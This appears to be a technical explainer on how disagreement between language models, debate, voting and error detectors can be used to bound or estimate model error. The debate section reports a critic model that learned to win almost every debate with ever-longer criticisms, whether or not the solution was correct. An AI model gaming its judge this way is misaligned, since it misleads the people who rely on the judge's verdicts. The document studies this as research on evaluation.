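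Voting can't settle a conflict between two responses, because each has one vote. Breaking the tie requires more answers, and if most of them contain the same error, that error will win. When more answers are available and a program can match them, voting is the sensible first step because it takes less compute than debate and is usually at least as accurate. Debate is more promising when a quotation, calculation or test could show that the majority is wrong.

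Several people can also read a debate and then vote. When Carro and colleagues combined such votes, a simple majority was right 62.5% of the time and a majority weighted by confidence 65.3%. When the people discussed the case instead, their accuracy barely changed.

### When the wrong answer wins

Debaters can converge on a wrong answer because models tend to switch to the majority's answer. Carro and colleagues measured this in panels of three judges, all copies of Claude Sonnet 4, that discussed a debate after reading it. Judges in the minority changed their answers 25% of the time, compared with 8% for those in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the minority changed their answers 54% of the time and the majority 5%.

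Minority judges gave up a correct answer more often (26% of the time) than they corrected a wrong one (18%), even though the judges who were right had reported more confidence. This may not mean that false arguments are more convincing, since the researchers had instructed each copy to hold a true or false belief, and those with false beliefs may have followed the instruction more firmly. In mixed panels of three, the pattern reversed, with minority judges giving up correct answers 19% of the time and correcting wrong ones 26% of the time.

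In a transcript, convergence looks like a change of answer without a new fact or argument. It is easiest to spot if the program saves each model's first answer. In one of Pecher's debates, Qwen3 Coder gradually persuaded the whole group that Mistral Large was also a Qwen3 Coder model, although the debate logs labelled Mistral Large correctly throughout. Debates can also fail without convergence. When asked for the Queen's exact words to her mirror in *Snow White and the Seven Dwarfs*, the models didn't address one another's arguments. The script would have settled the question, but reasoning can't recover a quotation that none of the models could recall.

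A persuasive answer can also beat a correct one by exploiting the judge's habits. In Kenton and colleagues' early experiments, the critic learned to write longer and longer criticisms and soon won almost every debate, whether or not the solution was correct. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a complicated mistake. Signs of this failure include a large difference in length between the arguments, a verdict that changes with their order, and a decisive quotation that the program couldn't find.

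The judge's explanation is often the most revealing part of the transcript. If a critic claims that a program fails on a certain input, a careful judge traces the program on that input. In the two pairs that didn't benefit from debate, Elasky and colleagues found that judges checked far less once they had seen a critique, and tended to summarise the criticism as if it were testimony.

A judge can correctly reject a solution because of a mistake that isn't there, while missing the real one. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides five datasets for detecting this, covering subjects including medicine, maths, science, coding and the constructed language Lojban. Experts marked or described the errors in many of the flawed solutions, so researchers can check whether a judge found the actual error as well as reaching the right verdict. In one set of coding examples, every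 argument reaches the right verdict about a program but misidentifies what is wrong with it.

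## What counts of disagreement prove about accuracy

Debate is meant to settle conflicts one at a time. People who only want to know how accurate the models are can count the conflicts without settling them.

### The bound for two models

Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions, and each question has exactly one right answer. Wherever their answers conflict, at least one model has made an error, so the number of conflicts can't exceed the two models' errors added together. In terms of rates,

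e₁ + e₂ ≥ d,

where e₁ and e₂ are the models' error rates and d is their disagreement rate. If both error rates were below d/2, their sum would be below d. The worse model must therefore be wrong on at least d/2 of the questions.

This bound can show that a model is less accurate than required. If both models must be at least 80% accurate, each may make at most 20 errors in 100 questions, so they can conflict on at most 40. A 41st conflict proves that at least one model is less than 80% accurate on those questions, but not which one. The proof covers only the questions asked. If they are a random sample from a larger set, 41 conflicts in 100 are compatible with a disagreement rate of roughly 31% to 51% in that set.

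The bound holds even if the models learned from the same data or tend to make the same mistakes, but it depends on the comparison method. Missed conflicts make d too low, which weakens the bound but leaves it true. False conflicts make d too high, which can make the bound wrong. For example, if two of the 41 conflicts are really paraphrases, only 39 remain and the alarm should not have sounded.

A low disagreement rate proves little about accuracy unless one model's accuracy is already known. Wherever the models agree, they are both right or both wrong, so their error rates can differ by at most the disagreement rate. If a model is 95% accurate on a set of questions and its replacement answers 3% of them differently, the replacement must be between 92% and 98% accurate.

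With more than two models, only one group of matching answers can be right. If five models split three, one and one, at least two are wrong. Adding up these minimums over all questions gives a lower limit on the total number of errors.

### Alarms for each label

A judge can have high overall accuracy and still get every item with one label wrong. If 90% of responses are good, a judge that approves everything is 90% accurate but never catches a bad one. Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj (2024), in *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers*, therefore require each judge to be more than 50% accurate on each label.

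In their example, language models checked 281 answers by Google's PaLM 2 to arithmetic problems. Mistral Large labelled 27 answers incorrect and 254 correct, while GPT-4 Turbo labelled 234 incorrect and 47 correct. Since Mistral labelled only 27 answers incorrect, it can have recognised more than half of the incorrect answers only if there were at most 53 of them. Similarly, GPT-4 Turbo can have recognised more than half of the correct answers only if there were at most 93. Both limits can't hold, because they add up to 146 and there were 281 answers. Whatever the right labels are, either Mistral must have missed at least half of the incorrect answers or GPT-4 Turbo must have missed at least half of the correct ones.

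In fact both failed. Mistral recognised 11% of the incorrect answers, and GPT-4 Turbo recognised 48% of the correct ones. The simpler bound also holds here but is much weaker. The judges disagreed on 209 answers (74%), so the worse one must have been wrong on at least 37%, whereas Mistral was actually wrong on 75%.

Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, extends the alarm to three labels, for judges who compare two chatbot replies and choose "model a", "model b" or "tie". The program considers every possible answer key, described only by how often each label occurs. For 25 comparisons there are 351 such keys. For each one, it looks for whole numbers nᵢ(r, l), the number of times judge i chose r when the right label was l, that meet three conditions:

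1. Added up over the right labels l, they give the number of times judge i chose r.
2. Added up over the judge's choices r, they give the number of times l occurs in the key.
3. For every label that occurs in the key, nᵢ(l, l) is more than half the number of times it occurs.

Searching for whole numbers that satisfy linear conditions like these is called integer linear programming. If the search finds no solution for any of the 351 keys, at least one judge is below the required standard, and the alarm sounds.

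This reasoning is sound, but the paper's example is wrong. It uses 25 comparisons from MT-Bench, graded by GPT-4 and by the benchmark's authors. One grader chose "model a" 5 times, "model b" 10 times and "tie" 10 times. The other chose them 4, 18 and 3 times. Corrada-Emmanuel concludes that the two can't both exceed 50% on every label. They can if the key contains 6 "model a", 14 "model b" and 5 ties:

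| Right label | Times in the key | First grader correct | Second grader correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model a | 6 | 5 (83%) | 4 (67%) |
| Model b | 14 | 10 (71%) | 14 (100%) |
| Tie | 5 | 5 (100%) | 3 (60%) |

The key also fits the paper's counts of how the grades paired up. The graders agreed 16 times: 3 times on "model a", 10 times on "model b" and 3 times on "tie". They disagreed 9 times:

| First grader | Second grader | Comparisons | Right label under this key |
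|---|---|---|---|
| Model a | Model b | 2 | Model a |
| Tie | Model a | 1 | Model a |
| Tie | Model b | 6 | Model b in 4, tie in 2 |

The paper illustrates the alarm with a key of 8 "model a", 9 "model b" and 8 ties. The second grader fails under that key, having chosen "tie" only 3 times, which means at most 3 of the 8 ties were recognised. But the alarm should sound only if the graders fail under every key.

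Corrada-Emmanuel's companion paper on disagreeing experts uses the same totals and claims that the alarm sounds at any threshold above 46%. The correct threshold is much higher. If both graders are to reach an accuracy of x on a label, it can occur in the key at most m/x times, where m is the smaller of the two graders' counts for that label. The smaller counts are 4, 10 and 3, so

25 ≤ (4 + 10 + 3)/x,

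which means that x can't exceed 17/25, or 68%. Since labels occur a whole number of times, the highest accuracy both can reach on every label is two-thirds, with a key of 6, 15 and 4. The counts therefore prove only that at least one grader was no more than two-thirds accurate on some label. (The companion paper's list of individual grades gives GPT-4 slightly different totals, but they don't trigger the alarm at 50% either.)

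According to the majority votes of human experts, both graders were less than 50% accurate on at least one label. So the paper's conclusion was true, but the counts of disagreement it relied on don't prove it.

The same calculation gives a stronger result for the arithmetic example. The smaller counts there are 27 and 47, which add up to 74, or 26% of 281, so at least one judge was at most 26% accurate on some label.

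An alarm that uses only each grader's totals can miss obvious failures. Suppose two graders judge the same 20 comparisons and each chooses "model a" 10 times and "tie" 10 times, but they never agree. Their totals are consistent with both being perfect, yet at least one must have made 10 or more errors. Corrada-Emmanuel has further equations for pairs of grades that cover such cases, but the d/2 bound is enough to detect this one.

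The alarm can also test a proposed answer key. Corrada-Emmanuel suggests treating the key as another grader. If the alarm sounds only when the key is included, either the key or one of the graders is at fault.

### Estimating error rates from three models

A lower limit can be far below the true error rate, as with Mistral. Estimating the error rate itself requires assumptions about how the models' errors are related. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, 2014) shows that three models are enough to do this for yes-or-no questions if each model is better than chance and their errors are independent.

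Two models agree on a yes-or-no question if both are right or both are wrong. If e₁₂ is the share of questions that both get wrong, their agreement rate is

a₁₂ = 1 − e₁ − e₂ + 2e₁₂.

Independence means that e₁₂ = e₁e₂. The disagreement rate is then d₁₂ = e₁ + e₂ − 2e₁e₂, which can be rearranged as

1 − 2d₁₂ = (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂).

Three models give three such equations with three unknowns. Suppose that models 1 and 2 disagree on 26% of the questions, models 1 and 3 on 34%, and models 2 and 3 on 38%. Writing u for 1 − 2e, the equations are

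u₁u₂ = 0.48, u₁u₃ = 0.32, u₂u₃ = 0.24.

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives u₁² = 0.64, so u₁ is 0.8 or −0.8. The assumption of better-than-chance accuracy rules out the negative value. Then u₂ = 0.6 and u₃ = 0.4, so the error rates are 10%, 20% and 30%. Without that assumption, error rates of 90%, 80% and 70% would fit equally well.

Shared errors can make this estimate wrong without any visible sign. Suppose the models answered 900 questions with these error rates, and someone adds 100 questions that all three get wrong in the same way. The number of conflicts stays the same, so the disagreement rates fall to 23.4%, 30.6% and 34.2%.

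| Model | Error rate on the first 900 questions | True error rate on all 1,000 | Estimate from disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2 | 20% | 28% | 17% |
| 3 | 30% | 37% | 26% |

All three models are now less accurate, but two of them look more accurate than before. If the models had answered the 100 extra questions correctly, every disagreement rate would have been the same, but the true error rates would have been 9%, 18% and 27%. No calculation that uses only disagreement can therefore distinguish the two cases.

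Checking a few answers against known correct ones can help distinguish shared errors from independent ones. In the example with shared errors, all three models agree on 559 of the 1,000 questions and are wrong on about 105 of those. Someone who checks 50 of the unanimous answers should find about nine errors. If the errors were independent, with rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, the same check would usually find one or none.

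Platanios and colleagues found that independence was a poor assumption even for programs designed to make different mistakes. They tested three classifiers from NELL, a system that learns facts from web pages, on questions such as whether "Monongahela" is a river. One classifier used the adjectives that appear with a phrase, another the verbs, and a third the surrounding words. Assuming independence gave error rate estimates that were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points, and some were outside the possible range of 0% to 50%.

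The second method allows errors to be related. Many sets of error rates fit the observed agreement, so the method picks the set in which errors are closest to independent. With four NELL classifiers, this reduced the average error of the estimates to 0.5 points. On a task that used brain scans to identify which passage of a novel someone was reading, the average error was 4.4 points with eight classifiers and 11 points with four. But the method still favours explanations with few shared errors, and language models share many errors.

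Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues also object that a model can have different error rates on questions whose answer is yes and questions whose answer is no. Suppose half the answers are yes, and two models each get 40% of those questions wrong and none of the others. Each has an overall error rate of 20%, so the formula predicts that both will be wrong on 4% of all questions. Even if their errors on the "yes" questions are independent, the real figure is 8% (half of 0.4 × 0.4).

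Their alternative estimates each model's accuracy on each label from how often each of the eight possible combinations of three yes-or-no answers occurs. It assumes independence only within each label. They point out that an impossible result, such as an irrational number for a share of a finite test, can reveal that this assumption has failed. This is a weak safeguard, because chance variation in a finite test would usually produce such numbers even if the models' errors were generally independent.

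### Disagreement between training runs

Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, found a simpler way to estimate the error rate of image classifiers. They trained the same kind of neural network twice and compared the two networks' labels for new images. If each network has an error rate of e, the disagreement rate could be anything from 0 to 2e, but in practice it was close to e. The table shows averages over 100 networks trained on photographs from CIFAR-10, which has ten categories.

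| Difference between training runs | Error rate | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of the training images | 33.5% | 30.2% |
| Training images | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Training images and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |

Jiang and colleagues prove that the disagreement rate and the error rate are equal on average if the networks are calibrated as a group. Calibration means, for example, that among images which 70% of training runs would label "dog", 70% are dogs. Suppose the only other category is "cat". Two random runs disagree about such an image with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42%. A random run is wrong about 30% of the dogs and 70% of the cats, so its error rate is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7, also 42%. The rates match because the second run's labels have the same distribution as the correct labels.

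It is hard to know whether the networks are calibrated. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, point out that checking this on new data requires correct labels, which could be used to measure the error rate directly. They also found that calibration got worse as the networks disagreed more, and worse still on images from a different source. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this circularity but think calibration may be a safe assumption for data similar to the training data. Kirsch and Gal also found that error rose almost linearly with disagreement, so the estimate may be useful even where the theory doesn't explain why.

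The proof also covers a single calibrated model that picks its answers at random according to its own probabilities. So in principle, someone could estimate a language model's error rate by asking it every question twice and measuring how often its answers disagree. But the estimate would be too low if the model makes confident errors or if chat training has made its answers more uniform.

### Estimates for language models

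Du, Advani and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Proxy for Human Labeling*, adapted the method to language models that extract key phrases from survey responses. They trained four copies of XLM-R, a small multilingual model, for each of ten languages and measured what share of the extracted phrases two copies had in common. To predict the score for Japanese, they fitted a line to the results from the other nine languages:

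predicted F1 = 0.809 × agreement + 0.096,

where F1 combines precision and recall. The prediction was 0.53 and the true score 0.57.

Predictions were off by an average of 0.025 for XLM-R, but by 0.09 and 0.13 for two larger models, GPT-4 and Curie (a version of GPT-3). For Curie's Japanese results, the method predicted 0.45 when the true score was 0.16. Fitting the line also requires labelled examples from other languages. Du and colleagues still preferred this method to using GPT-4's output as an answer key, which gave XLM-R an English score of 0.39 instead of 0.71.

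Other researchers use agreement to rank tasks or models without converting it into an accuracy estimate. In *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026), DeepSeek-V4, GLM-5-Turbo and Qwen3.5-Plus inferred people's ethnicity from their names in eight settings. The models' agreement had a rank correlation of 0.98 with their accuracy, so a researcher could use agreement to decide whether the task is feasible for a new population. *Evaluating LLMs Without Oracle Feedback* (2025) reports correlations of 0.93 for GPT-3.5 and 0.86 for GPT-4o Mini between accuracy and the ratio of consistent to inconsistent labels. The model with the highest ratio was the most accurate in 60% of cases.

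These correlations may not hold for a new task. In *Agreement Is Not Validity*, three models that diagnosed students' maths mistakes agreed with each other more closely than two human raters did before discussing their differences. A researcher who relied on agreement would have overestimated the models' accuracy.

Agreement can also help correct a model's stated confidence, and averaging well-calibrated confidences gives an estimate of accuracy. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) learns confidence scores from whether sampled answers agree, without using known correct answers. Across 36 combinations of models and datasets, the method's calibration error stayed fairly stable on harder tasks, while the errors of two other label-free methods rose substantially.

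More elaborate statistics don't remove the need for assumptions. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) simulates a model that labels 500 items ten times each, with correlated errors. Truly positive items make up 30% of the set, and the method has to estimate that share from the model's labels alone. When the rate of "yes" labels was only 20 percentage points higher for positive items than for negative ones, the estimate was 21 points too high. When the rate was 30 points lower for positive items, the estimate was 30 points too high. In both cases, an estimate from just the 50 items with known true labels was nearly as accurate as one that also used all the model's labels.

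## Using one detector on many kinds of task

Detectors often stop working on a new kind of task, and a few answers already known to be right or wrong can also show whether this has happened. In *The Origins of Stochasticity*, Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested up to 16 detectors per model on trivia questions (TriviaQA), school maths (GSM8K) and short programming problems (HumanEval). The table shows the AUROC of two methods that compare repeated answers: SelfCheckGPT and the average dissimilarity between pairs of answers.

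| Model | Method | Trivia | School maths | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | SelfCheckGPT | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Average dissimilarity | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3 4B | SelfCheckGPT | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3 4B | Average dissimilarity | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | SelfCheckGPT | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Average dissimilarity | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.41 |

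Both methods did best on trivia with the two small models but on maths with DeepSeek-V3, so results from one model don't reliably predict results from another. On code, both methods were mostly close to guessing or worse, though these figures have a margin of error of about 0.05.

The models in this test gave only their answers. When four of them also wrote out their reasoning, the detectors' ranking scores rose by an average of 33% on maths and 5% on trivia, but fell by 2% on code. Part of the gain on maths may have come from the models getting more answers right, which raises two of the three ranking measures that Ou and colleagues averaged.

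Adding more models doesn't remove the differences between tasks, as Hamidieh and colleagues' results on ten datasets showed.

Using a detector on a new task can require changing the rule for treating two answers as the same, the assumption about how many answers can be right, the correction for length, and the threshold.

### What counts as the same answer

A comparison method should ignore differences that don't matter, and these depend on the task.

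| Task | What to compare | Different but compatible |
|---|---|---|
| Short factual answers | Meaning | "JFK" and "John F. Kennedy" |
| Maths | Final results | "1/2" and "0.5" |
| Code | Outputs from the same inputs | Two orders for items that tie |
| Long-form text | Individual claims | A detail that only one text includes |
| Moral or political questions | Factual claims, separately from recommendations | Two defensible priorities |
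| Agent work | End results, such as changed files | Two routes to the same result |

Even two kinds of short answer can need different methods. Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024) compared detectors on eleven tasks in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*. Methods that compare repeated answers did well on TriviaQA and on questions about a passage, but did much worse than token probabilities on multiple-choice questions. When an answer is a single letter, repeated answers can't differ much, and an NLI model can't compare the meanings of "A" and "C" from the letters alone.

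The format of a question also affects how often models decline to answer. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports that models chose an "unknown" option on 34.5% of true-or-false questions but on at most 7.4% of questions with four options. Without that option, they got 52.5–83.4% of the affected true-or-false questions right (guessing would give 50%). A detector that treats "unknown" as a sign of error would therefore flag true-or-false questions more often, partly because of their format.

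Comparing the text of two programs is a poor way to tell whether they do the same thing. Two programs can sort a list by different methods and always produce the same output, while changing "<" to "<=" can introduce a bug. Differential testing, which compares the programs' outputs on the same inputs, is a better way, though two correct programs can give different outputs when a problem has several correct answers, such as two equally short routes between two places.

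It also helps to measure how far apart the programs are. *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) tests this on GPT-3.5 Turbo's solutions to problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. Two distance-based scores had correlations of −0.59 and −0.62 with the solutions' test results, compared with −0.24 for semantic entropy, which only sorts programs into groups. (The correlations are negative because greater uncertainty goes with fewer passed tests.)

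Evidence is scarcest for agents, which use tools to carry out tasks in many steps. Neither LM-Polygraph nor Ou and colleagues' comparison includes them. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) proposes future work on agents' errors, including planning impossible actions, calling tools that don't exist, and getting the state of the environment wrong.

Comparing two agents step by step would probably raise many false alarms. Once one agent opens a file and the other runs a test, they have different information, so their next actions can differ without either being wrong. Comparing end results avoids these false alarms but reveals a mistake only after the agent has made it. Another option is to save the state before an important step, ask several models for the next action, and check whether those actions are compatible. This reasoning is based on how agents work and needs testing.

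### How many answers can be right

Ou and colleagues point out that a creative prompt can have many valid responses, and that further training can't remove this variation. On creative tasks, a detector that flags varied responses will mostly flag good ones.

Moral and political questions often mix factual claims with judgments about what matters. Two responses about a wealth tax may disagree about how much money it would raise, and a detector can flag that conflict. If they agree on the facts but recommend different policies, calling either one an error requires a stated standard. A standard can also allow both responses, as OpenAI's specification did for some of the prompts in Zhang and colleagues' stress test.

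Some disagreements arise because the question is vague. Berlin and Swanda measured this at Cisco in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026). Six models labelled WildChat conversations for harassment, hate speech and non-violent crime, first using a short definition of each category and then a detailed one. The detailed definition of harassment is over 300 lines long and covers cases such as hostility towards an AI and abuse of fictional characters.

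Berlin and Swanda compared Claude Opus 4.6 with each of the other five models. With short definitions, Opus and the other model disagreed on about 2 to 66 conversations per 1,000, depending on the model and category. Detailed definitions reduced disagreement in every comparison, bringing it below 3 per 1,000 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Mini. The table shows disagreements over whether a conversation contained harassing material.

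| Model compared with Claude Opus 4.6 | Short definition (per 1,000) | Detailed definition (per 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.1 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 42.2 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 66.2 | 6.8 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 29.3 | 1.9 |

The same model can classify a request differently when given a different definition. GPT-5.4 applied six definitions of non-violent crime to requests from HarmBench, a safety benchmark, and disagreement between definitions ranged from 209 to 587 per 1,000. Before writing the detailed definitions, Berlin and Swanda found that Cisco's documents contradicted one another on whether criticism of a public figure's professional performance is harassment. Two models that read such documents can disagree even if neither has misread them.

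Less disagreement doesn't necessarily mean more accurate labels. The detailed definitions exclude many borderline cases, and models agree easily when almost everything falls outside a category. For example, only 16 conversations in the sample counted as harassment under the detailed definition. On HarmBench, however, labels based on the detailed definitions also matched human experts' decisions better than labels based on shorter definitions did.

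Even with detailed definitions, the three largest models still had 191 disagreements. Most of those that Berlin and Swanda checked by hand were ambiguous. In some, one model applied a rule about slurs while another applied the exception for educational material. GPT-5.4 Nano's disagreements looked more like mistakes. In 93% of its disagreements with Opus, Nano flagged the conversation and Opus didn't, often because Nano reacted to a harmful word and ignored the exceptions.

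One way to check whether a vague question caused a conflict is to add the missing rule and ask the models again. If the conflict disappears, the original wording probably caused it. If it remains, one of the models may be wrong, or the new rule may still be unclear.

### Length

Response length affects detectors in different ways. LM-Polygraph measures detection by discarding the most suspect answers first and checking how much the average quality of the rest improves. A score of 0 means that this works no better than discarding answers at random, and 1 means that it works perfectly. These are the benchmark's results for Mistral 7B and Stable LM 2 12B, grouped by the number of characters in the answer:

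| Method | 1–2 | 7–24 | 86–138 | 211–1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Average similarity, using NLI entailment | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Average similarity, using NLI contradiction | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.20 |

For very short answers, token probabilities work at least as well as comparing repeated answers and take much less compute. For the longest answers, measuring entailment between answers works far better than measuring contradiction, probably because NLI models label most pairs of long texts neutral. But entailment may be low only because one answer omits something the other includes. The length groups also contain different tasks, so length may not explain all of the differences.

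Scores based on token probabilities can be biased by length even when quality is constant. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token answer has a probability of 35% and a 50-token answer 0.5%. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) found in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* that averaging over the tokens, which should remove this bias, can reverse it. With Llama 3.1 8B, longer answers tended to get lower uncertainty scores on averaged measures such as perplexity.

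Their correction fits a straight line that predicts the uncertainty score u from the length L, then subtracts the prediction:

corrected score = u − (αL + β).

Suppose α is 0.02 and β is 0.3. A 20-token answer with a score of 0.9 has a predicted score of 0.7, so its corrected score is 0.2. A 40-token answer with a score of 1.0 has a predicted score of 1.1, so its corrected score is −0.1. After the correction, the shorter answer is more suspect than the longer one.

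Fitting this line doesn't require known correct answers, but the line has to be refitted for each task. The correction suits translation, where length has little to do with quality. In school maths, longer solutions are wrong more often because harder problems need more steps, so removing the whole effect of length would discard useful evidence. For maths and summaries, *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* therefore adds back the part of the effect that reflects quality. This step requires labelled answers.

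Length can also make a detector look better than it is. Researchers often use a program to grade answers by comparing them with a reference answer. If the program wrongly rejects long answers and the detector gives long answers high scores, this shared bias raises the AUROC.

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, compared seven ways of marking answers right or wrong. When marking was based on word overlap or embeddings, answer length alone was competitive with real detectors. When LLM judges marked the answers, length ranked last. The judges also agreed best with human marks on 450 answers. Santilli and colleagues recommend LLM judges, but only after people have checked the judge on the new task. They also warn against using the same model in both the judge and the detector, because its mistakes could then raise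 the detector's measured performance.

### Thresholds and base rates

A threshold that works on one task can produce mostly false alarms on another, even if the detector recognises errors equally well on both. Suppose it catches 70% of wrong answers and wrongly flags 20% of right ones. If e is the share of answers that are wrong, the share of flags that are correct is

0.7e / (0.7e + 0.2(1 − e)).

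When 10% of 1,000 answers are wrong, the detector flags 70 of the 100 wrong answers and 180 of the 900 right ones, so only 28% of its flags are correct. When 40% are wrong, it flags 280 of the 400 wrong answers and 120 of the 600 right ones, so 70% of its flags are correct.

| Answers that are wrong | Flags per 1,000 answers | Flags that are correct | Unflagged answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
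| 2.5% | 213 | 8% | 1% |
| 10% | 250 | 28% | 4% |
| 40% | 400 | 70% | 20% |
| 74% | 570 | 91% | 52% |
| 93% | 665 | 98% | 83% |

Error rates do show differences this large between kinds of task. In Cherif's test, four small models gave wrong answers to 2.5% of commonsense questions, 74% of open-domain questions and 93% of questions about misconceptions. Error rates can also vary within one kind of task. In LM-Polygraph's test on biographies, 17% of one model's claims in English were unsupported, compared with 59% of another model's claims in Russian.

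For agents, the error rate depends on whether the detector checks steps or whole runs. If 2% of steps are wrong, independently of one another, 64% of 50-step runs contain at least one error. With the detector in the example, about 7% of flags on single steps would be correct, compared with 86% of flags on whole runs. A detector that checks every step therefore needs a much lower false-alarm rate.

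Cherif chose thresholds on each set of questions and applied them to the others. The thresholds from the two difficult sets had an average F1 of 0.82–0.85 on those sets but only 0.06 on the commonsense questions. Most of this drop comes from the sets' different error rates, not from a failure of the thresholds to carry over. Flagging every answer would give an F1 of 0.85 and 0.96 on the difficult sets and 0.05 on the commonsense questions, so even the results on the difficult sets are no better than flagging everything. The commonsense set also contained only five wrong answers.

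Three of the six detectors gave reversed scores. Semantic entropy, for example, was higher for right answers than for wrong ones, because the small models expressed right answers in more varied ways. Changing the threshold can't correct a reversed score, and labelled answers are needed to detect the reversal.

Detectors that learn from labelled examples can have the same problem even without a visible threshold. *SHAM-Bench* (2026) tests models trained to mark false passages in a text. A model trained mostly on summaries with few errors marked too little text in other sets of summaries, while a model trained on question answering marked too much when errors were rare. Both tended to reproduce the error rates of their training data.

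Thresholds carry over better between similar tasks. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) reports that thresholds chosen on LongFact, a benchmark of long factual answers, kept error rates broadly close to their targets on FactScore, a similar benchmark. They controlled errors less well there than on LongFact.

*Knowing When to Quit* (2026) uses half of the questions in a single dataset to set a threshold that makes a model abstain at a chosen rate. On the other half, the actual rate was within 1.2 percentage points of the target on average. This shows that the share of flagged answers is easy to control without knowing the correct answers, but not that the flagged answers are wrong.

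Controlling the error rate requires labelled data, as *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) points out. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) uses the detector only to rank answers, then tests a series of thresholds on labelled data. It accepts a threshold only if there is strong statistical evidence that the error rate among unflagged answers is below a chosen limit. This works with any detector, but a poor one must flag most answers to meet the limit. The guarantee assumes that new questions resemble the labelled ones.

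### Checking a detector on a new task

A small labelled sample is enough to detect serious problems. The numbers below come from ordinary sampling calculations.

1. **Define a right answer.** Two people label the same 30 responses separately. If they often disagree, the question or the definition needs more detail before anyone tests the detector.
2. **Label a random sample.** About 200 responses are a reasonable start, and the people labelling them shouldn't see the detector's scores. They should continue until they have at least 50 wrong and 50 right answers. This takes about 125 responses if 40% are wrong, and 500 if 10% are.
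3. **Measure the ranking.** Calculate the AUROC of the detector, and the AUROC of response length alone for comparison. With 50 answers of each kind, an AUROC of 0.75 has a margin of about 0.10 either way.
4. **Choose the threshold on one half of the sample and test it on the other.** Measure the share of errors caught, the share of right answers flagged, and the share of flags that are correct. If the detector catches 70% of 50 errors, the margin is about 13 percentage points. With only five errors, it is about 40.
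5. **Read the false alarms.** Record whether each one came from a faulty comparison, a vague question, or a real conflict in which the flagged answer was right.

If errors are too rare for a random sample to include enough of them, people can label a sample of flagged answers and a separate sample of unflagged ones. Suppose the detector flags 2,500 of 10,000 answers. If 28 of 100 labelled flags are correct, there are about 700 errors among the flagged answers. If 4 of 100 labelled unflagged answers are wrong, there are about 300 errors among the rest, so the detector catches about 70% of all errors. If 8 of those 100 unflagged answers were wrong instead, the estimate would fall to 54%. Labelling more of the unflagged answers, perhaps 300, would make the estimate more reliable.

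Checking that unflagged answers are safe to use takes fewer labels. If at least 5% of unflagged answers were wrong, a random sample of 59 would have less than a 5% chance of containing no errors. So finding no errors in such a sample is good evidence that the error rate is below 5%, provided the same sample wasn't used to choose the threshold.

| Warning sign | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| AUROC near 0.5 | The comparison method doesn't suit the task, or most errors are confident or shared |
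| AUROC well below 0.5 | Right answers vary more than wrong ones |
| Length alone does as well as the detector | The detector mostly measures length |
| Most false alarms are paraphrases | The rule for matching answers is too strict |
| People can't agree which answers are right | The question is too vague |

After the check, a change in the share of flagged answers can signal a problem without new labels. The detector in the example flags 25% of answers when 10% are wrong. If it starts to flag 45%, the error rate may have risen to 50%, or different prompts may be causing more false alarms. Labelling a new sample can show which happened. A steady share is less informative, because a model update could replace varied errors with confident ones while false alarms increase.

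## How the approach compares with benchmarks that have answer keys

The labelled sample that people use to check a detector is a small benchmark. Public benchmarks serve the same purpose on a larger scale. MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, has 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and anyone can score a model by comparing its answers with the key.

### What an answer key adds

An answer key gives a model's accuracy directly, whereas disagreement between models only sets a lower limit on the worse model's error rate. The key also exposes errors that all the models share.

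Scores on a fixed set of questions also stay comparable over time. If one model scored 70% in 2024 and another scores 80% in 2026, the second is more accurate on those questions, even if nobody can run the first any more. A disagreement rate is harder to interpret, because a fall from 30% to 20% between two generations of models could mean that the models became more accurate or that their mistakes became more alike.

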